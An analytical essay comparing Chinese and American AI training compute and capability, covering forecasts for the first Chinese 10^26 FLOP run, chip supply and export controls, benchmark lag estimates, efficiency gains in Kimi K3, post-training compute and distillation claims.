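The first Western model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI presented on 17 February 2025. Epoch AI first estimated its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and later at 3.5 × 10^26. Even the lower figure is seven times the highest estimate for any earlier Western model on Epoch's list, which is 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, though a few models on the list have no estimate.

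The median Metaculus forecast was that a Chinese developer would do the same after 11.6 months. Counted from Grok 3, that delay would end in early February 2026, and the upper-quartile delay in June 2026. By November 2026, more than 20 months had passed. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the forecast's quartiles gives a delay that long a probability of only about 10%.

A single forecast like this can fail through bad luck, but growth rates already suggested a longer delay. The first Chinese model above 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP came out 21 to 26 months after the first American one, and Chinese training compute has since grown more slowly. If it grows 2.9 times a year from K3's 2.06 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in January 2028. If it grows 3.5 times a year, it would get there in October 2027. That would be 32 to 35 months after Grok 3.

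A single company could still make up the difference quickly. K3's training compute would have to grow only about fivefold, and TII in Abu Dhabi increased its own sixteenfold from one model to the next. But the largest runs are growing too. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question about 10^27 FLOP in September 2025, the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times the estimate for K3.

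### Chips for a run of 10^26

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 48 times as many chip-days as a run at the 2023 threshold. The table uses the same speeds and utilisation as before. It compares the number of chips needed for a three-month run with the estimated number that Chinese customers bought legally or, for Huawei, with its reported 2024 output.

| Chip | Assumed utilisation | Chip-days | Chips for 90 days | Share of known supply |
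|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 or H200 | 40% | 2.9 million | 33,000 | 28% of H800s |
| A100 or A800 | 40% | 9.3 million | 103,000 | 32% |
| H20 | 40% | 19.5 million | 217,000 | 15% |
| Ascend 910B | 30% | 10.3 million | 114,000 | 57% |

China as a whole has enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run. The Nvidia chips it bought legally up to April 2025 have about the combined arithmetic speed of 440,000 H100s, and a three-month run would occupy 7% of them. Individual companies have far fewer. By Omdia's estimates, Baidu and Alibaba each bought too few H800s in 2023 to finish the run in three months. Tencent could have finished it in about two months by using all 50,000 of its H800s. If the 230,000 Hopper chips that ByteDance reportedly ordered in 2024 were all H20s, the run would have taken all of them 85 days.

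In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped legal sales. It agreed in July to grant licences, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and almost seven times as fast as the H20, so 33,000 H200s would be enough for the run. Large deliveries do not seem to have followed, and there is no reliable public count of the H200s that reached China.

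Moonshot's report on K3 is weak evidence of access. Moonshot tested K3's ability to write fast chip software on an H200 and on a chip from a second, unnamed vendor, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (2026). Such a test needs very few chips, and Moonshot didn't say where the H200s were.

Renting chips abroad avoids most of these limits. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says Chinese companies can do this easily, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Foreign data centres can also offer newer chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell in China, such as the B200. The B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so about 14,000 could finish the run in three months at 40% utilisation, or about 28,000 at 20%. Tom's Hardware reports that Congress passed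 a bill to close this route in January 2026, but probably only the House of Representatives had passed it, since Patel still described renting as easy in July.

In principle, Huawei's chips could handle a run of this size. The newer Ascend 910C combines two 910B-type processors, so the run would need about half as many chips as with the 910B. But these chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed next to the processor, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory, and Chinese manufacturers were only beginning to produce their own. Each customer also gets few chips. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascend 950s would take about six months to perform 10^26 FLOP, even if each chip were as fast as an H100.

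Chips constrain Chinese labs at 10^26 FLOP, mainly because chips used for the run can't be used for anything else. According to a headline listed beside 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions three days after it launched K3 because it was short of computing power. A start-up in that position can hardly set aside 33,000 H100s for three months. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably could, but they would have to delay experiments or limit their own products.

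Cost also matters more at this scale. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, as much as MiniMax spent on cloud computing for training in all of 2024. If final runs take between 12% and 23% of a lab's research compute, the lab would need a research compute budget of roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion. Moonshot was seeking $2 billion in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dawn, so a run of this size would be a very large but possible commitment.

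### Months behind in performance, years behind in compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the usual way to compare models across many tests. It gives each model a single score that accounts for each test's difficulty. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

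Estimates from 2026 are a little lower. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Comparing trend lines instead of individual models gives a lag of 6.1 months. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that its V4-Pro model trails the frontier by about three to six months on reasoning tests.

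Epoch AI has also found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is relevant because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, though it leaves out closed Chinese models. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which would be seven months of progress at the frontier's average rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The measured lag may be shorter because the frontier rose unusually quickly in early 2026, so that 8 points took less time.

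Other measures make the lag look much smaller. scaling01 also calculated it from the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Tests of AI agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of that index, and K3 is particularly good at those. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models is 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index, but converting a difference in scores into time requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

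K3 does worse in mathematics and computer security. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a British institute found K3's security skills far behind the frontier. Release dates can also understate the lag, because American labs may test finished models for longer or hold back the strongest ones. scaling01 therefore considers the measured gap an underestimate. A fair estimate of the lag is about half a year for general performance and longer in some fields.

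The lag also depends on whether one looks backwards or forwards. The backward-looking lag is the time since American models reached the score that Chinese models have now. For a forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model in April 2026. This projection assumes that the Chinese trend continues unchanged. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that K3's preliminary score is exactly on that trend, which is some evidence against a sudden catch-up.

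In training compute, K3 is at about the level that GPT-4 had reached 40 months earlier. The estimates by Epoch AI contain even more striking pairs:

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 138.5 |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

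DeepSeek matched Grok 3 six months later with about a hundredth of the compute. This comparison exaggerates the Chinese advantage in efficiency, because xAI used unusually large runs for its scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, much like the Chinese models. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, the best American model that month, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times that for K3.

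### How labs make up for missing compute

More efficient designs account for part of the difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. If this means that K2's design would need 2.5 times the compute for the same result, K3's run was equivalent to spending about 5 × 10^25 FLOP on K2's design. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, explains some of the changes. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. K3 also uses only 16 of its 896 specialised experts for each token. Moonshot measured the 2.5-fold gain itself. American labs make similar improvements but seldom publish them, so the gain is a better explanation of how Chinese models improve than of why they keep up with American ones.

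Reinforcement learning adds ability after pre-training. For example, Epoch AI lists the same training compute, 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for the April and July 2025 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but gives them scores of 139.4 and 145.3. Further post-training raised the score by as much as the frontier gains in five months. Some of the increase may have come from the July version working through every problem at length, which takes more computation when someone uses the model but doesn't add to its training compute.

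Post-training also makes compute totals less reliable, because the formula doesn't include it. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from V3, at 4.0 × 10^24, or 18% more. Epoch's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is 40% above the formula's result for K2, presumably also because of post-training.

For K3, the addition could be larger still. Moonshot first trained nine specialised versions, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them. It created 51.2 million sandboxes, small simulated computers in which a model can practise tasks, according to genaiassembling. That number covers training and evaluation, and Moonshot didn't say how many tokens the model generated in them. Generating a token and training on it takes about eight FLOP per active parameter. At an assumed 100,000 tokens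 per sandbox:

8 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (51.2 × 10^6) × 10^5 ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This would add about a fifth to the pre-training estimate. At a million tokens per sandbox, K3's maximum text length, reinforcement learning would have taken twice as much compute as pre-training, for a total of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training could therefore put K3 well above GPT-4 scale, but even under this extreme assumption the total is below 10^26 FLOP.

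DeepSeek's new attention design reduces the computation needed for this kind of training. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per generated token as the earlier V3.2, although it has more active parameters. A lab with few chips can use the freed computation to train its models on longer tasks.

Distillation from American models is the most disputed explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of training on 3.4 million exchanges with its model Claude. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the text DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on. That is too little to replace pre-training, but good examples of how to solve hard tasks could still be very valuable in post-training. K3's weakness in mathematics and security fits this explanation, since a model trained on another's answers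 may do best on the kinds of task those answers cover. But a lab that concentrated its own training on programming and agents could produce the same pattern.

Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks distillation alone cannot explain K3's results, according to The Decoder. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also suggests that distillation has limits. If K3 was trained on as much text as V4-Pro, Moonshot used about seven times as much pre-training compute for K3 as for K2. It would have had little reason to pay for that if copying a stronger model's answers had been enough.
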